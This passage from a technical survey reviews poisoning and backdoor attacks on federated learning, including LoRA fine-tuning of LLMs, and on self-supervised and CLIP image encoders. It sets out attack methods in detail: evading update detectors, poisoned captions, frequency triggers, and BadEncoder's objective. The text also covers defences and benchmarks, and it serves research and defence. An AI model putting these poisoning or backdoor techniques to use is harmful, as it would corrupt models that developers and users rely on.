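$$(1-\alpha)^2 A_h B_h + \alpha(1-\alpha)(A_h B_m + A_m B_h) + \alpha^2 A_m B_m .$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the malicious product has a weight of only 0.04 and each mixed product has 0.16, so the attacker needs many rounds. In *Gradient Assembly Poisoning*, the attacker first fine-tunes its own copy of the model to give wrong answers, which yields a target pair of matrices. It then moves the shared averages gradually towards that pair and keeps each matrix within the range it estimates for honest clients.

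Dong and colleagues simulated ten clients, two of which were malicious and worked independently. The attackers knew how the system combined updates but had no access to the server's internals or other clients' data. The experiments covered five models, from GPT-2 to the 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Neither a limit on the matrices' size nor a statistical method called spectral signatures caught any of the malicious clients. FoolsGold, which looks for clients with similar updates, caught 1.2% of them.

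The effect on the models' answers was less consistent. The share of answers with explicitly malicious content rose from 1.4% to 6.6% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 0.3% to 5.6% for ChatGLM-6B, but only from 0% to 0.7% for GPT-2. The headline increase of more than 800% in factual errors corresponds to a rise from 0.8% to 7.6% in one category of questions. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the paper's text says that the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference answers, fell from 0.83 to 0.71, but the results table shows a rise from 0.77 to 0.83. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the attack evades separate checks of $A$ and $B$ than that it reliably damages a model. Dong and colleagues suggest also checking the product $AB$, which requires extra computation, but they report no test of this defence.

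Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe-FedLLM* that malicious LoRA updates can be easy to tell apart from benign ones when the attacker only poisons its data. They simulated ten clients with 500 examples each and selected three per round. Between 20% and 50% of the clients were malicious. These clients trained normally on harmful conversations, did not try to disguise their updates and did not know about the defence.

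Under plain averaging, even two malicious clients made the model considerably less safe. With one pair of honest and harmful datasets, 90.8% of Llama 3.1-8B's responses to harmful requests passed a simple safety check when all clients were honest, compared with 60.8% with two malicious clients and 45.8% with five. With three malicious clients, the pass rate was only 60.2% under Multi-Krum and 51.5% under the trimmed mean, two aggregation rules designed to resist such attacks.

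The proposed defence trains a linear classifier in advance on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. It uses only the direction, not the overall size, of changes to the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. In tests on Llama, a version that scored each client's final update caught every malicious one but flagged 2.5% to 17.2% of honest ones. Its precision declined as training changed the shared model. Another version, *Shadow-Level*, has each client train a second LoRA copy that the server uses only for detection. It caught at least 99.3% of malicious updates and flagged at most 0.6% of honest ones. With three malicious clients, it restored the safety score to 91.9%.

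The classifier learned from the same kinds of harmful data that it later had to detect. It also requires all clients to start from the same initial LoRA values, and a classifier trained for one language model may fail on another. Shadow-Level also depends on the client's cooperation, because the client trains the second copy. A client that controls its software could train that copy on clean data while sending the server an update trained on harmful data. Tao and colleagues did not test any attacker that adapted to the defence.

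## Federated attacks and defences tested side by side and at production scale

Researchers who propose a new attack or defence usually choose what to test it against. Comparative studies run many attacks and defences through the same simulation. These studies cover the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, as well as empirical defences, which are supported by test results.

### How the empirical defences work

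*Norm-bounding* limits the length of each update. If an update $g$ is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the server multiplies it by $\tau/\|g\|$, which shortens it to length $\tau$ without changing its direction. The server then averages the updates as usual.

Suppose 100 clients have equal weight and $\tau = 1$. Without the limit, a malicious client can send an update of length 100 and move the shared model by 1. With the limit, it can move the model by at most 0.01 per round. If the honest updates together move the model by 0.2 in a useful direction, the malicious client has at most a twentieth of their effect. Late in training, when the honest average may have shrunk to 0.01, one client can cancel it. A client that pushes in the same direction for 1,000 rounds can move the model by up to 10 if honest updates don't counteract it. They do counteract it when overall accuracy falls, but they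 are unlikely to correct a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in honest data.

*FLTrust* compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small set of clean examples. Let $g_0$ be the server's update and $g_i$ the update from client $i$. The client's trust score and the combined update are

$$s_i = \max\left(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\right), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j} \sum_i s_i\, \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i .$$

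An update at 60 degrees to the server's gets a score of 0.5, and one at more than 90 degrees gets zero. The rescaling gives every update the same length as $g_0$, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a larger one. The attacker can still push the model in a direction perpendicular to the server's update. The perpendicular component of its contribution is proportional to $\sin\theta\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between its update and the server's, and is largest at 45 degrees.

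*FLDetector* (2022) checks whether a client's updates are consistent over time. An honest client computes its updates from the same data in every round, so they should change only as the shared model changes. The server predicts each client's next update as

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $\hat H_t$ is an estimate, from earlier rounds, of how gradients change when the parameters move. The server scores each client by the average gap between its predicted and actual updates over recent rounds. If the scores fall into two distinct groups, it removes the clients with the larger gaps. Like client momentum, this method needs a history for each client, so it does not suit phones that take part only once.

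*Clustering defences* sort a round's updates into groups and discard the groups that look malicious. The simplest ones always form two groups and keep the larger. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnCAgg* that this throws away honest updates in rounds without an attack and keeps the wrong group in rounds where malicious clients outnumber honest ones. Density-based methods do not fix the number of groups in advance, but they can mistake scattered honest updates for outliers and a tight bunch of malicious ones for a trustworthy group. FLAME groups updates by the angles between them, shortens those in the main group to the median length, and adds noise to the result.

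### The argument that production systems are hard to poison

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that most published threat models do not describe real systems. They considered eight kinds of untargeted attacker, who may poison data or updates, may or may not see the model, and may act once or throughout training. They rejected six:

- Two kinds poison updates without seeing the model. That is contradictory, because anyone who controls a client's software can read the model it receives.
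- One poisons updates but acts only once, although the same access would allow a stronger, continuous attack.
- Two can see the model but only poison data. An attacker who has already broken into the device would tamper with the update directly.
- One keeps adapting its poisoned data without seeing the model, and so has nothing to adapt to.

Two attackers remain: one who falsifies data once, without seeing the model, and one who controls devices and manipulates updates throughout training. Querying the app does not help the first attacker, because the model that answers users on the phone is not the one being trained.

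They argue that large attacks are impractical mainly for economic reasons. They estimate that compromising a phone costs roughly $25, so compromising 25% of the phones running a keyboard app with a billion users would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also need to evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much control over people's phones could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might be able to control that many phones, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

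The same prices look less prohibitive at the lower ceilings they consider practical, which are 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. An attack using 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million in hardware, which a state or a large competitor could afford.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated attacks at these ceilings on 34,000 clients for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for the Purchase shopping records. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round. The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies with plain averaging:

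| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The results section doesn't match the FEMNIST row. It starts from 82.3% and reports a loss of about 5 points for data poisoning and only 2 for model poisoning. Both sets of figures contradict the common belief that a single malicious client always stops plain averaging from producing a useful model.

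Shejwalkar and colleagues say this is because the server rarely picks a malicious client. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 picked per round, about one round in 200 includes one, or two or three rounds in a run of 500. But the attackers multiplied their updates by up to $10^{20}$, and Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that one such update is enough to ruin the model. The reported accuracies are the highest that the model reached in any round, so a model that trained well until round 300 and then collapsed still counts as accurate. This measure is too generous unless the operator tests every version and can go back to a good one.

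The rarity of malicious clients also offers less protection in larger rounds. Production systems may pick up to 5,000 clients at a time, and if 0.01% of all clients were malicious, about 39% of rounds that size would include at least one. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves found that picking more clients made model poisoning more damaging under plain averaging, though not under robust aggregation rules.

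Defended systems did better. With 1% of clients malicious, which is ten to a hundred times the ceilings, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings under norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious, accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points under norm-bounding. Even with 10% malicious, norm-bounding did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST and about as well on CIFAR-10.

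This matters because norm-bounding needs little computation. With 5,000 clients, it calculates the lengths of 5,000 updates, whereas Multi-Krum compares about 12.5 million pairs of updates, each with as many numbers as the model has parameters. Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2022 that production systems used only plain averaging, and they presented norm-bounding as an adequate improvement that adds little computation.

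Limiting how many examples each client may train on gave similar protection against data poisoning. The strongest attacks of this kind used 20,000 to 50,000 false examples per malicious client, whereas an honest client had about 20 to 50. With a limit of 100 times the honest average, these attacks had a negligible effect on the robust rules. The app can enforce this limit itself, because an attacker who only poisons data does not control the software.

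For cross-silo training, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions, with some users submitting poisoned data. The attacks had a negligible effect even under plain averaging, because either honest users outnumbered malicious ones within each institution, or honest institutions outnumbered the few that received all the poisoned data. They did not simulate model poisoning by an institution because they had ruled it out as unrealistic.

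### Fake clients, malware and backdoors

Fake clients would weaken the economic argument, because an attacker can run them as emulated phones on rented computers. In 2022, Cao and Gong proposed such an attack, MPAF, in which the attacker picks a model that performs badly and every fake client sends a greatly enlarged update that pushes the current shared model towards it. The attack requires no honest data or hijacked phones.

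Mouri and colleagues included MPAF in their simulation of 50,000 clients, 20% of them fake. Under plain averaging, the attack removed 70 of the model's 71 points of accuracy. The loss was 16 to 17 points under the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, 6 under FLTrust and 4 under the median. MPAF's crude enlargement of updates therefore works best against a server with no defence. Mouri and colleagues did not test norm-bounding, which counters this enlargement directly by limiting the size of each update.

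Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that attackers could not add fake clients. They argued that a company that cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should improve its checks on devices before it deploys federated learning. This moves the problem from the aggregation rule to device attestation, in which the phone's hardware or operating system confirms that it is a genuine phone running the genuine app. To control 1% of all clients, an attacker needs about 10 million fakes for an app with a billion users, but only about 1,010 for one with 100,000. The production-scale argument is therefore much weaker for small services with open registration.

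Mouri and colleagues also reject the view that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. They cite malware such as Triada and Joker, which spread through Android phones, as evidence that an attacker could infect the many devices XFED needs. But they don't estimate how many phones in a real federated system such malware could reach. Their main experiments assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which is 200 to 2,000 times the ceilings in dispute, and so don't address the disagreement over how likely such a large infection is.

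A more important limit of the production-scale study is that it covers only untargeted attacks. Its appendix notes that simple label flipping, which had no effect as an untargeted attack even on an undefended system, can insert a backdoor despite advanced defences. The study's low ceilings on the share of malicious clients do not rule out backdoors either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues backdoored a word-prediction model with eight malicious clients, 0.01% of the total, which is the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as practical for model poisoning. That experiment used plain averaging, so it does not show what eight clients could do under a norm limit.

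### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

FLPoison, the benchmark in *SoK* (2025), tests both kinds of attack together. It combines 15 attacks with 17 defences, two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 settings. Clients send an update after a single training step in one algorithm and after more training in the other. The data is divided either evenly or so that each client has many examples of some classes and few of others. The simulations resemble a group of institutions more than a large network of phones, because they had only 20 to 50 clients and every client took part in every round.

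Eight of the attacks are untargeted, and the other seven are backdoors or targeted label changes. For each type, the table gives averages over the attacks, algorithms and data divisions. A good defence scores high in the accuracy columns and low in the success columns.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attack, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks and backdoors, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
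|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm-bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

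DnC ("divide and conquer") takes a random sample of the parameters, finds the direction in which the clients' updates vary most, and removes the updates that lie furthest along it.

Norm-bounding improved accuracy under untargeted attacks but barely reduced the success of backdoors. This is the clearest evidence that the recommendation of Shejwalkar and colleagues does not apply to backdoors, at least when a large share of clients is malicious. A short update can still contain a backdoor, and enough malicious clients sending short updates can have the same effect as one client sending a long update.

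No defence was best in every column. FLTrust protected accuracy almost completely, yet nearly half of the targeted attacks and backdoors on CIFAR-10 succeeded against it. Multi-Krum blocked most of those, but on MNIST it did worse than plain averaging under untargeted attacks. FLAME performed most consistently. Krum had low attack success rates, but it loses accuracy even when there is no attack, which the table does not show. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison without attacks, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy and plain averaging 86.6%, because Krum uses only one client's update per round.

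Simple attacks did surprisingly well. Random noise lowered the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50.3%, as much as the Fang attack, which searches for the most harmful update that Krum will accept. *A Little Is Enough*, whose updates stay within the spread of honest ones, left accuracy at 70.1%, compared with 71.2% without an attack. Updates inconspicuous enough to pass every filter may be too small to do much damage. The averages also include several defences that look only for subtle patterns and miss crude noise, so they apply to an attacker who does not know which defence it faces.

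Skewed data hurt the defences most on MNIST. The next table shows accuracy under untargeted attack when clients send an update after every training step:

| Defence | MNIST, even data | MNIST, skewed data | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounding | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |
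| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% |

Without an attack, skewing the data lowered average accuracy by only 3 points on MNIST and by 12 on CIFAR-10. Much of the fall on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from harder training, whereas on MNIST most of it comes from the attacks. Skewed data can strengthen an attack such as Min-Max, which can move its updates further when honest updates differ more. Averaged over all defences, Min-Max left accuracy at 87.2% with even data and 27.6% with skewed data. When clients trained for longer on CIFAR-10 before each update, skewing the data lowered accuracy under Min-Max by only about 2 points. Backdoors showed no consistent trend with data skew, though the best defences against them became less effective with skewed data.

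FLTrust's advantage depends on the server having clean examples, which in FLPoison follow the same distribution as the clients' data. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, consider this assumption contrary to the privacy guarantees of federated learning. Mouri and colleagues still recommend FLTrust where an operator can collect such data, and otherwise suggest Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. The defences differ more as the number of attackers grows. When the malicious share in FLPoison's MNIST tests rose from 10% to 48%, accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35 points with Krum, 20 with FLAME and 1 with FLTrust or DnC.

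Some of the alternatives require too much computation to be practical. DeepSight, which inspects how each client's model behaves on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long per round as plain averaging. DnC took 735 times as long, and rules such as the median and Krum took 15 to 53 times as long.

### Attacks that the benchmark did not include

A benchmark tests defences only against the attacks that exist when it is built. FLPoison recommended FLAME for systems that face model poisoning, but about a year later the stronger variant of XFED cut the accuracy of systems defended by FLAME by 44 to 79 points.

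Zhang and colleagues consider attackers who behave honestly in some rounds, either to earn trust or to make the number of attackers in each round unpredictable. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and each decides by a coin toss whether to attack. On average ten attack, but in about 41% of rounds eleven or more do. A trimmed mean that drops ten values from each end may then fail to remove every malicious value.

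EnCAgg needs at least two clients that the server knows to be honest, but it does not need to assume a number of attackers. It reduces every update to the two directions in which the updates vary most, groups them by density, and uses the distance between known honest clients to set how close members of a group must be. A small generative model then creates artificial points at the edge of the honest group, so that unusual but honest updates can join it in a second round of grouping. Zhang and colleagues report that EnCAgg beat existing defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news-recommendation dataset with both low and high shares of malicious clients. Their attackers did not know which defence the server used. An attacker who knew could try to hide its changes outside the two directions that the server examines.

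Evaluation errors have also distorted results on backdoors. Dao and colleagues found that most backdoor implementations add the trigger after the software has rescaled the image, although a real attacker can change only the original picture. The code for the A3FL attack allowed impossible pixel values, and the attack became much weaker when they corrected the error. The code for another attack, 3DFed, miscalculated distances inside the DeepSight defence, making the defence look worse than it is. The Neurotoxin experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor, which casts some doubt on how long it would last on new inputs.

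Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, re-examined the claim that dividing a trigger among several clients makes a backdoor stronger. They point out that the original comparison set four attackers with one fragment each against a single attacker with the whole trigger, so it changed both the number of attackers and whether the trigger was split. In 875 simulated training runs, they added the missing case, in which several attackers all use the whole trigger.

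Adding attackers raised the success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Placing the fragments in the four corners of the image brought a gain on three datasets, but the original compact layout brought none. The aggregation defences filtered split and whole triggers about equally well, so splitting did not provide the stealth that earlier papers claimed.

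The split did matter for repairing a model after training. *Neural Cleanse* reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model and retrains the model to ignore it. After this repair, the success rate was 23 points higher for backdoors trained with fragments in the corners than for those trained with a whole trigger. Models trained on fragments had learned several triggers instead of one. Their best single fragment achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defence that passes a test with the complete trigger may therefore leave working fragments behind. These results cover image classifiers attacked with patch triggers, and all experiments except the tests of defences used plain averaging.

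### Secure aggregation and proofs of bounded updates

Nearly all these defences require the server to read each client's update, which Dao and colleagues state as an assumption of their benchmark. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent the server from reading individual updates, because they can reveal private information about a client's data.

In the usual design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 0.9, 1.0 and −20 for one parameter. A and B share the number 41, A and C share −13, and B and C share 7.

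| Client | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +41 − 13 | 28.9 |
| B | 1.0 | −41 + 7 | −33.0 |
| C | −20 | +13 − 7 | −14.0 |
| Sum | −18.1 | 0 | −18.1 |

The masks cancel, so the server learns the correct sum. But it can't identify C as the attacker from the third column, where A and B look more extreme. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value reveals nothing about the true one. They also let the server remove the masks of clients that drop out.

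FLTrust, FLDetector and clustering therefore stop working, as the median and Krum do. The server could divide the clients into small groups and compare the groups' sums, but discarding a suspicious group of ten may discard nine honest clients, and smaller groups give each client less privacy. Norm-bounding is easier to preserve because a client can shorten its own update before masking it, but a malicious client can skip that step undetected.

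A cryptographic proof can close this gap. Together with its masked update, the client sends a *commitment*, a kind of sealed envelope that fixes the update's values without revealing them. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed values satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j^2 \le \tau^2 ,$$

where $g_1, \dots, g_d$ are the update's values. The client must also prove that the masked update contains the same values as the commitment, or it could seal a harmless update and send a different one. And because the arithmetic wraps around, a sum of enormous squares could come out as a small number, so the proof has to limit the size of each value too.

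Limiting only the individual values is simpler but much weaker. If each value can be at most 0.01, an update with a million parameters can still have a length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$. Proofs over so many values also use computing time and data on phones.

If every client supplies a valid proof, one malicious client in 100 can again move the average by at most $0.01\tau$ per round, even though the server never sees its update. The proof does not restrict the direction of that movement or show that the client computed its update from honest data. It therefore restores the protection that norm-bounding gave against untargeted attacks in the production-scale tests, but leaves the weakness against backdoors that FLPoison measured.

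## Laboratory attacks on self-supervised image and image-text encoders

Contrastive training makes an encoder give similar vectors to things that occur together, such as two crops of one photograph or a photograph and its caption. Self-supervised training has no labels to falsify, but an attacker can exploit this behaviour by publishing material in which a trigger and a target concept occur together.

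### How a trigger becomes associated with a concept

Suppose an attacker pastes the same small patch onto many photographs of Rottweilers. Li, Pang and colleagues, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, explain the effect with a simplified model. They assume that the encoder $f$ mixes the features of a clean image $x$ with those of the trigger $r$:

$$f(x \oplus r) = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, f(r),$$

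where $x \oplus r$ is the image with the trigger added and $\alpha$ is the trigger's share of the features. Contrastive training raises the inner product of the vectors for two altered copies of this image. If $x^+$ and $r^+$ are the dog and the patch as they appear in the second copy, that product is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\right].$$

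The first term matches dog with dog and the second matches patch with patch. The last term matches patch with dog, so ordinary training moves the patch's features towards those of Rottweilers. The last term's weight, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, is 0.25 when the trigger makes up half of the features and 0.09 when it makes up a tenth or nine tenths. A very faint or very strong trigger should therefore work badly.

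Li and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of target-class images among the nearest neighbours of triggered images rose from zero to about 100% and then fell back to zero. The attack success rate followed the same pattern. In supervised training, success reached about 100% and stayed there, because wrong labels tie the trigger directly to the class.

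### Poisoned captions

Captions give the attacker the most direct control. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis first targeted a single picture. To make a model like CLIP label it "basketball", they added copies of it to the training data, each with a different caption that mentioned basketball.

The captions have to vary because training can match a picture to a caption either by moving the picture's vector towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's vector towards the picture's. When one picture has many different captions, moving the picture's vector is simpler. Removing exact duplicates does not stop the attack, since the attacker can make each copy of the picture unique by adding a little random noise.

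"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" reports tests on 32 models trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million image-caption pairs from the web. With three poisoned pairs in the training set, the models gave a picture chosen by the attacker the label the attacker wanted, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs in a set of 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

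Researchers planted a backdoor by adding a small checkerboard patch, covering less than 1% of the picture, to many different pictures and giving them captions of the target class. With 300 poisoned pairs among three million, the backdoor worked about half the time when the model classified pictures by comparing them with category names. Pairs of pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary pictures. The poisoned models were not significantly less accurate on clean pictures.

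With fewer than about 300 poisoned pairs, the patch worked better in a fixed corner because the model could learn the pattern more easily. With more pairs, random positions were far more effective.

A trigger can also be something that already appears in pictures. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes an attack that assigns the target label to unaltered images containing a chosen concept. However, the attacker in this paper has full control of training, unlike someone who only publishes captions.

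### Poisoned images without text

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested the Rottweiler scenario on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They pasted a patch at random positions onto half the images of one class, about 650 images or 0.5% of the dataset. After pre-training, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features, using clean images and correct labels for 1% of the data. They then added the patch to all 5,000 validation images, 4,950 of which belonged to other classes, and counted how many of these the classifier assigned to the target class. The table summarises ten experiments, each with a different class and patch:

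| Training method | Clean encoder, average | Poisoned encoder, average | Poisoned encoder, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 96 to 1,480 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 289 to 3,682 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 14 to 2,520 |

All three methods train the encoder to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of an image. The attack's average success rates were 9%, 29% and 17%. It had much less effect on methods that do not match copies. The average count was 58 for Jigsaw, which learns by working out the order of shuffled image pieces, and 63 for RotNet, which learns by guessing how far an image has been rotated. These older methods are poor substitutes because their classifiers were only about 20% accurate, compared with 50 to 60% for the methods in the table. A masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, was 64% accurate and had an average count of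 82. Some of this resistance may come from the later training, which adjusted the whole encoder instead of only a classifier.

The attack seems to depend on the patch appearing in both copies of an image, not on random cropping sometimes leaving it in only one. When Saha and colleagues trained MoCo v2 with the patch always in one copy and never in the other, the average count fell from 461 to 52. The encoder can match two copies by the dog they both show and ignore a patch that appears in only one, but learning the patch helps it match them when both contain it.

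*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) needs no trigger. It joins a picture the attacker wants misclassified to a picture of the target class, side by side or one above the other. When random cropping takes one crop from each half, contrastive training makes the vectors for the two pictures similar. The attack changes the model's label for the chosen picture only.

In one study, researchers poisoned 1% of the pre-training data and ran ten trials for each combination of datasets, each targeting one picture. With CIFAR-10 as the pre-training set, the attack succeeded in eight trials for everyday objects, nine for face masks and five for satellite images. With the full ImageNet dataset, it succeeded in seven trials for face masks, but poisoning 1% of that dataset means poisoning about 13,000 images. Carlini and Terzis needed only a few captions to change a single picture's label, which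 suggests that text makes the attacker's task much easier, although the data and models also differed.

Patches and joined pictures are visible to anyone who looks. Random cropping can also cut a patch out. The attack of Li and colleagues, called CTRL, instead adds a faint repeating pattern across the whole image:

1. Separate the image's brightness from its colour.
2. Convert the colour information into frequencies, which describe how quickly it varies across the image.
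3. Strengthen two chosen frequencies and convert the result back into an image.

The pattern covers the whole image, so almost any crop contains it, and people notice small colour changes less than changes in brightness. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images, all from the target class. Depending on the training method, the attack succeeded on 62 to 85% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, 42 to 84% on CIFAR-100, and 20 to 39% on ImageNet-100. They also report a 99% success rate, but that required making the pattern five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images.

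These experiments left out the blurring that many contrastive methods apply to images during training. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, repeated the attack with blurring. CTRL succeeded on only 11 to 22% of CIFAR-10 images and fewer than 5% of ImageNet-100 images, though they also halved the share of poisoned images for ImageNet-100. When they removed the blurring, success on CIFAR-10 rose to 40 to 81%. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine patterns like CTRL's.

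### Tampering with a published encoder

An attacker who can distribute an encoder can alter it directly instead of poisoning its training data. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers two such attackers, a dishonest provider and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. Either attacker needs some unlabelled images and at least one reference image of the target class, but not the data that others will use to train their classifiers.

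The attacker starts with a clean encoder $f$ and adjusts a copy, $f'$, to minimise

$$L = -s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(x_{\text{ref}})\big) - \lambda_1\, s\big(f'(x_{\text{ref}}),\, f(x_{\text{ref}})\big) - \lambda_2\, s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big),$$

averaged over the unlabelled images $x$. Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $e$ is the trigger, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference picture, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The objective has two parts. The first two terms make the attack effective by moving triggered images towards the reference picture and keeping that picture where the clean encoder put it. The last term hides the attack by leaving the features of clean images unchanged.

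Jia and colleagues used a white square in the corner as the trigger and "truck" as the target class. They pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and then trained a classifier for the STL10 photographs, which also fall into ten classes. Removing each term in turn gave these results:

| Term removed | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Triggered images move towards the reference | 76.5% | 9.5% |
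| Reference stays in place | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| Clean images stay in place | 50.1% | 9.1% |

A classifier built on a clean encoder is 76.1% accurate and labels about 10% of triggered images "truck". The last term helps the attack succeed as well as hiding it. Without it, the classifier became so inaccurate that it misclassified the reference picture and gave the triggered images the same wrong label. Across six combinations of datasets, the full attack succeeded on 95 to 99.7% of triggered images. It was also highly effective on encoders that Google and OpenAI had published, including CLIP.

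Whether the attack succeeds can depend on the reference picture. Of three truck pictures, one gave a success rate of 99.7%, another 11.6% and the third 0.2%. Using all three together gave 99.2%, because the attack works if the downstream classifier labels at least one of them correctly. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the risk of choosing a bad picture by using several.

### How a clean classifier inherits the fault

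The developer who builds a truck detector on the altered encoder may have perfectly clean data. The classifier $g$ receives only the encoder's vectors, never the images. It learns from correctly labelled trucks that vectors near $f'(x_{\text{ref}})$ mean "truck". The encoder places any triggered image close to that same vector, so

$$g\big(f'(x \oplus e)\big) \approx g\big(f'(x_{\text{ref}})\big) = \text{truck}.$$

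None of the developer's labelled images contains the trigger, so training never corrects the mistake and checking the labels would not reveal it. Encoders that learned a backdoor from poisoned data pass it on in the same way, though less reliably. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work when CLIP compared pictures with category names but fail in a classifier trained on the same encoder's features, and they did not explain the difference.

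The developer may also fine-tune the whole encoder instead of only training a classifier on its output. In one CIFAR-10 test of CTRL, this lowered the attack's success rate from 86% to 72%. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant in a published encoder until a developer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data.

A backdoor can even affect tasks that do not include the target class. Li and colleagues poisoned pre-training on CIFAR-100 and then trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, which has different classes. The classifier was 55.7% accurate on clean images and 20.5% accurate on triggered ones. It tended to assign triggered images to classes similar to the missing target.

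### Suppressing the rest of the picture

Until recently, poisoning image data worked much less well than altering an encoder. Chen and colleagues say this is because earlier poisoning attacks taught the encoder to associate the trigger with the target class but not to ignore the rest of the image, such as a panda.

Let $u$ be the target's vector, with length 1, and split the vector of a triggered image into a part of length $a$ along $u$ and a part of length $b$ at right angles to it. Their cosine similarity is

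$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}} .$$

If $a = 0.6$ and the panda contributes $b = 0.8$, the similarity is 0.6. Reducing the panda's contribution to 0.2 raises the similarity to 0.95 without strengthening the trigger's association. BadEncoder makes this reduction automatically because it moves all triggered images to the same place, whatever they show.

*Noisy Alignment* achieves a similar effect through poisoned data alone. Like PoisonedEncoder, it joins two pictures and relies on random cropping. One half is a picture of the target class, and the other is an unrelated picture with the trigger at its centre. When one crop comes from each half, they share no object, so the encoder can match them only by linking the trigger to the target class. The unrelated pictures vary, so the encoder also learns to ignore them. Saha and colleagues' one-sided test failed because the dog was in both copies, which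 gave the encoder an easier way to match them. Chen and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of cropping, the best layout puts the two pictures next to each other with no margin.

They compared this with earlier attacks on ImageNet-100, again with about 650 poisoned images. CorruptEncoder chooses positions for the trigger and the target object that make useful crops more likely, while BLTO trains a network to generate the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate for four contrastive training methods:

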